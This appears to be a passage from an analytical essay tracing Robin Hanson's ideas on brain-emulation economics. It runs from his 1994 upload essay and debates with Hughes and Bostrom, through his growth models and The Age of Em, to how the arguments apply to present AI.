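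Hanson said he had mainly tried to forecast. Economists usually start with a baseline scenario, the simplest lightly regulated version of a situation, and then see how policies would change it. They can start from that scenario without recommending it. Hughes replied that nobody calls a future a "dawn" without being excited about it, and that Hanson mentioned taxes only as something politicians might be forced into.

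Both were partly right, because the analysis of wages is a forecast, but Hanson also advised readers to speed up the technology and "sow seeds of acceptance" for it. Hughes had also taken the essay to describe a ruling elite, but in 2006 Hanson said his scenario was consistent with either high or low inequality among uploads. Later, in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, Hanson (2014) expected the longer lives of ems to make wealth among them more unequal.

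Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, and Hanson asked who the poor would be. If a family of a million copies earned $1 a year each, every copy would be poorer than almost any human, but the family would have an income of $1 million. A human with $10,000 would be richer than any one copy but poorer than the family. The human might also be closer to starvation, because humans cost far more to keep alive. Hanson asked whether that should count if the human could upload but refused. He also suggested that the poorest of all might be the uploads that a limit on copying prevents from existing.

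Hughes answered that he could want a roughly equal society without settling these cases. He agreed that copy families pose a serious problem for democracy, which assumes separate individuals, and suggested a legislature with one house representing personalities and another representing bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they would soon diverge. He thought a human's higher cost of living should count for something, but much less if the human had turned down the chance to upload.

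Besides a tax on copies, Hughes supported a basic income, and noted that Moravec had proposed extending social security to everyone once robots took over human jobs. He also suggested a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that uploads spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. If the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, he wanted governments to slow it down. He was also willing to restrict copying, because he thought only people who already exist have rights.

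Hanson replied that any policy that raised upload wages far above the cost of making uploads would prevent most of them from existing and would be hard to enforce. In his example, running an upload costs $1 a year, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, while secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, the authorities would have to inspect every computer that can run uploads efficiently, or know how many workers each product needs. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone". Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages more than tenfold, perhaps from $1 a year to $10.

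Hughes compared this to speeding. He sped on his drive to work every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but cheap automatic tracking could catch nearly every speeder. Voters could then decide how much surveillance they wanted. His point about the cost of detection is reasonable, and the same inspections could find pirates' hidden slaves. But one country could not do it alone, and the two men agreed on the need for global governance.

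### The value of poor lives

Much of this disagreement depends on whether it is good to create a person whose life is poor but worth living. In the debate, Hanson said it is. He was glad that others had created him and thought they deserved praise for it. He therefore saw the many lives that a limit on copying would prevent as a reason against the limit, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes held that we should make future people as happy as possible but have no obligation to bring them into existence.

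Hughes saw in Hanson's view what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a million people had 100 units of welfare each. A billion people with 1 unit each would have ten times the total, so anyone who cares only about the total must prefer the larger population, even if their lives are barely worth living. Hanson replied that he had never found this conclusion repugnant.

Even someone who agrees with Hanson needs to know whether the uploads' lives would be worth living. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against projecting our own feelings onto them. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but a typical upload might not. We could ask the uploads, but selection makes their answers harder to interpret. If lenders favour uploads who value life when it is hard, most uploads will say that their lives are worth living.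 They may be right, since people who enjoy hard work have better working lives, but they may also have come to accept conditions that give them very little pleasure.

### Bostrom's case for global control

Hughes ended the debate by recommending a more careful response to Hanson than his own. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom cites Hanson's essay for the economics of uploading and asks what happens if competition continues to select among minds. He presents two bad outcomes as possibilities.

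In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads save money by buying arithmetic, language and eventually decisions from specialised modules, until no conscious minds remain. The economy might be rich and complex, but nobody would benefit from it. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work. Humour, friendship, art and play disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom considers whether such activities might survive as a way to show off ability, as a peacock's tail does. He doubts it, since uploads reproduce by copying and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly.

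Hanson expected selection to preserve any leisure that makes people more productive in the long run, but Bostrom is concerned about leisure that does not. Hanson also told people who did not want to be copied widely to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". *Racing Toward The Spike* quotes him as saying that an upload who limits its copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth". Bostrom would see even this outcome as a disaster, because minds that only compete would use up resources that others could have spent on better lives.

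Hanson gives three reasons not to leave the matter to the market. The more productive minds might steal from the others or get governments to favour them. People's values may drift over time, and those who stop caring about play will multiply. If a million people each want playful minds to exist in the distant future, each can leave someone else to pay for it.

Bostrom also argues that a government that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Hughes would therefore need his limits on copying as well if he wanted to include uploads in his proposed basic income.

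Hanson and Bostrom both prefer taxes to bans. Hanson would use the tax to compensate people who lose from uploading, while Bostrom would tax ways of living that threaten to crowd out worthwhile ones and subsidise the worthwhile ones, so that minds with interests beyond work can compete. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he argues that only a "singleton" could succeed, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive singleton could become permanent.

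## From the essay to The Age of Em

In 1994 Hanson wrote that the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies, and that total wealth would rise. He didn't say how fast wealth would rise, although his advice to live on investments depends on the rate. Over the next six years he estimated from a model of the economy that output might double every 18 months, and from a comparison with earlier accelerations in history that it might double every week or two.

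### The 1998 growth model

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the model to the Extropians' mailing list on 30 September 1998. In the paper, better known as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson starts from a standard growth model:

output = *A* × *L*^*α* × *K*^*β* × *M*^*γ*

*A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents give the weight of each input. Hanson changes the model by also counting as labour any machine intelligent enough to do a human's job. Such a machine replaces a worker, while an ordinary computer makes workers more productive.

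At first intelligent machines cost too much for anyone to buy, so wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep adding them until the wage falls to what a computer must earn to be worth buying, which is proportional to its price. If interest rates hold steady, wages then fall at the same rate as computer prices. In Hanson's example computer prices halve every two years, so after ten years the wage is a thirty-second of what it was.

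The growth rate of output is

growth = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology (1 per cent), *h* is human population growth (1.5 per cent) and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 per cent). Hanson sets *α* at 0.25, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year. When machines take over human work, labour's weight passes to computers, so *α* drops to zero and *γ* rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent.

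The top of the fraction grows fivefold, because the weight once given to slow human population growth now goes to machine workers, which rapidly get cheaper. The bottom halves, because the economy can now use its own output to make more labour. Together these changes speed up growth about tenfold. In this example, the number of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months. Output grows more slowly than that, so output per worker keeps falling.

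Humans could still grow rich if they kept a constant share of the capital. When a member of the list read the paper as predicting poverty for all, Hanson replied that his results were consistent with humans getting all the consumption.

The prediction about wages is more fragile than the one about growth. In a variation Hanson mentioned, rich people insist on being served by humans in some jobs. If these jobs keep a weight of 0.05, output still doubles every 27 months, but human wages rise with output instead of collapsing.

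Hanson called his numbers conservative because he held the pace of technical progress fixed. When he let technology improve with experience, shifting one percentage point of weight from humans to machines was enough to make growth accelerate without end. But he also assumed that new capital is usable as soon as someone pays for it, which makes fast growth easier.

### The argument from earlier accelerations

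The second figure came from historical data. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version, revised in 2000, describes the whole record as three eras of steady growth.

| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
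| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next era speeds up growth by as much as one of these did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson sent this result to the mailing list in March 2000 under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, because he was now more or less predicting the "singularity" (a period of extremely rapid change) that other members had talked about for years.

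The precision is misleading. Hanson also fitted a simpler curve, which adds a separate era starting around 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years. Its average error was 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the curve he preferred, but it allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Because the two curves fit almost equally well, the data can't establish whether the economy would double in weeks or in years.

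The 6.3 years in the table is also an estimate of the doubling time industry was heading toward. The actual doubling time was about 15 years, and Hanson thought the world was still partway through a slow transition to faster growth. World growth has instead slowed since the 1960s. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he started with the 15-year figure and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times and got a doubling time of a week to a month, but those inputs give three weeks to three months.

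### Finney's question

In October 2004 Finney reposted a popular version of the historical argument to the list and asked how Hanson reconciled his prediction that uploads could quickly push the economy into very fast growth with one of his own papers. Only months before he announced the growth model, Hanson (1998) had concluded in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a single new technology was unlikely to do this.

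The earlier paper gives two reasons for doubt. First, investors race to start each promising project as soon as it offers an ordinary return, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. A technology that improves only some projects may therefore leave growth unchanged. To speed up growth greatly, it has to improve even the worst project that anyone still funds. Second, production needs many inputs at once, such as land, energy, specialised workers and regulatory approval, and whichever improves most slowly holds back the rest.

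Hanson answered the first point well in his 2008 article. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and almost every project needs human time and attention. Cheap copies would therefore improve nearly all projects, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which is less than a tenth of the American economy. He added that people can make machine workers much faster than raise children, that the cost of workers would fall with the cost of computing, and that a larger computer industry would innovate faster.

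The second difficulty remains. If output doubles every two weeks, the supply of buildings and power must grow at roughly that pace too, and the 1998 model avoids the problem by making new capital available at once. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, raised a similar objection to *The Age of Em* on the blog Econlib (2016), arguing that other constraints would prevent such explosive growth. A doubling time of a year or two, as in the growth model, leaves much more time for construction and permits than one of a week or two.

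The speed also affects Hanson's advice to save. In the essay that Finney reposted, Hanson imagined growth of 6 per cent in 2040, 8 per cent in 2042, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. People who waited for proof before buying assets might have only a few years to do so. He warned that people with only their labour could starve.

### From "upload" to "em"

Apart from these papers and posts, Hanson mostly set the subject aside because he was advised that it would hurt an academic career. He returned to it in public with the 2008 article, written for a magazine read by engineers. In the published opening, he says he expects a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he remarked that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come. In a later book chapter, *The economics of brain emulations* (Hanson,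 2009), he complained that technologists foresee technologies in detail and then rely on amateur intuitions about society.

Hanson took longer to settle on his vocabulary. The 2008 article mostly uses "robots" and "whole brain emulation", and in a blog post that November, he called the emulations "bots". By his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he was using "em", short for emulation.

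Oxford University Press published *The Age of Em* in 2016, and a revised edition with 18 per cent more text followed in 2018. Hanson told Future Thinkers that the book resembles a science fiction novel without a plot or characters. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

### What the book kept and what it changed

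*The Age of Em* (2016) keeps the central argument of the 1994 essay. On the book's website, Hanson describes training an em for a job and copying it a million times, after which ems displace humans in most jobs. In the talk that previewed the book, he again predicted that wages would fall quickly to the cost of the competing machines. The book's main addition to the economics is a growth rate, with the economy doubling every few weeks. In the essay, Hanson said only that wealth would rise.

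Copy families became "clans", which Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) describes as all the ems descended from one human. The essay warned that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the book allows for a few hundred originals, perhaps a thousand, with billions or even trillions of copies in each clan. In the essay, lenders look for upload candidates who are capable and can live on little, while in the talk firms scan the smartest and most conscientious workers they can find. Hanson thought social life would be oddly familiar, because an em who had never met a particular George would already know what Georges are like.

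Speed has far larger consequences in the later work. In the essay, Hanson mentioned that fast uploads might seem like gods to slow ones. In the talk, he assumed that an em could run up to ten million times faster than a human at a cost roughly proportional to its speed, and he worked out how this would affect firms and cities. A company of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates needs 21 people in its top three layers. One em running 21 times faster could do all their jobs, with far fewer meetings. But fast ems notice delays that humans don't. Two ems at 16 times human speed can share a virtual room comfortably if their hardware is within about 1,000 kilometres, but at 256 times human speed the limit is about 60 kilometres. The fastest ems would therefore crowd into city centres, where space is most expensive.

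The Age of Em keeps the essay's tiny bodies and its rule that a body must shrink as the mind speeds up. An em running at a thousand times human speed would need a body less than two millimetres tall. Tiny bodies matter less in the book, though, because Hanson guessed that about 80 per cent of em work would be office work in virtual reality.

Short-lived copies are more central in the talk than in the essay, where they appear mainly as business gambles that fail. In the talk they are an ordinary way to organise a day. Hanson's example is a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day free. He remembers a life of leisure, although he and his copies spend about 99 per cent of their combined hours on plumbing. Hanson also added a gentler alternative to ending, in which an em that is no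 longer useful retires at a thousandth of its former speed, which costs very little.

In The Age of Em, humans still live on investments. Hanson compares them to retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone relies on. This comparison is a little stronger than the 1994 one with tall and short people, since retirees, like humans in an em economy, own things and do not work.

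Caplan's first complaint about the book, that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind, applies equally to the essay. In the talk, Hanson had said that whether humans regard ems as conscious hardly matters, because his subject is the ems' own world. He can forecast wages on that basis, but his view that a population of poor copies is a good outcome requires that the copies feel something. He had in fact said in the 2008 article that such machines would be conscious.

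### AI before uploads

The 1994 scenario depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. Hanson kept to this order for a long time. In 2004 he thought that uploading would probably succeed within about half a century, while AI software could take centuries at its then-current pace. His 2015 grant proposal, *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, treated steadily accumulated software as a separate route to human-level AI, but *The Age of Em*, published a year later, still assumes that ems come first.

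Part of Hanson's evidence was an informal survey of AI researchers. He asked how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and they usually answered 5 to 10 per cent, which at a constant pace leaves centuries to go. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the book in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) and, according to Bayesian Investor's summary, complained that Hanson rejected surveys that used validated methods and preferred informal ones that suited his own views. Hanson defended his question on the grounds that it drew on what experts had seen in their own fields, which gives an outside view. That was a reasonable way to avoid wishful forecasts, but it works only if progress continues at the same pace.

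AI is already doing part of the work that Hanson expected uploads to do first. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Brain emulation is much further from doing paid work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the roughly 139,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, and an upload needs a working model of each neuron as well as a map of the connections.

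Much of the economics carries over, because the 1998 model does not require the machines to be people. When a list member asked Hanson why he had assumed the machines were slaves, he answered that he had not, and that slavery made no difference to his results. In a 2025 model of wages, Restrepo likewise assumes nothing about what the machines want. Training is still a large one-time expense, and each copy still costs little. Owners of capital still gain, while people who have only their labour are at risk.

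AI may follow a different path. Hanson expected ems to be about as good as humans at most tasks, so a small fall in their price could make them competitive in a huge number of jobs at once. Present AI is less even across tasks. In the same report, OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code that serves models. This unevenness is closer to a later part of the 1998 paper, where computers take over jobs one type at a time and raise the value of the work that humans still do. Hanson calculated that machines could still go from a quarter of job types to three quarters in only four years, if the human advantage is three times greater in a job three quarters of the way up the scale than in one a quarter of the way up.

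The steps that depend on human wants carry over less easily to programmed AI. Hanson told Horgan in an interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that programmers can write desires into software directly, whereas ems inherit theirs. A program need not have a minimum acceptable income. In the invented example of the contract lawyer, the wage falls from $10,000 to $3,000 only after a long selection of less demanding copies. An AI lawyer with the same hardware and running costs could start at $3,000. Lenders would not need to search for people who value life when it is hard, and there might be no values limit.

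Hanson's defence of low wages also loses its main support when applied to AI systems. He argued that uploads who copy themselves show that they think the copies' lives are worth having. A company that starts another thousand copies of an AI system shows only that it expects them to be profitable.
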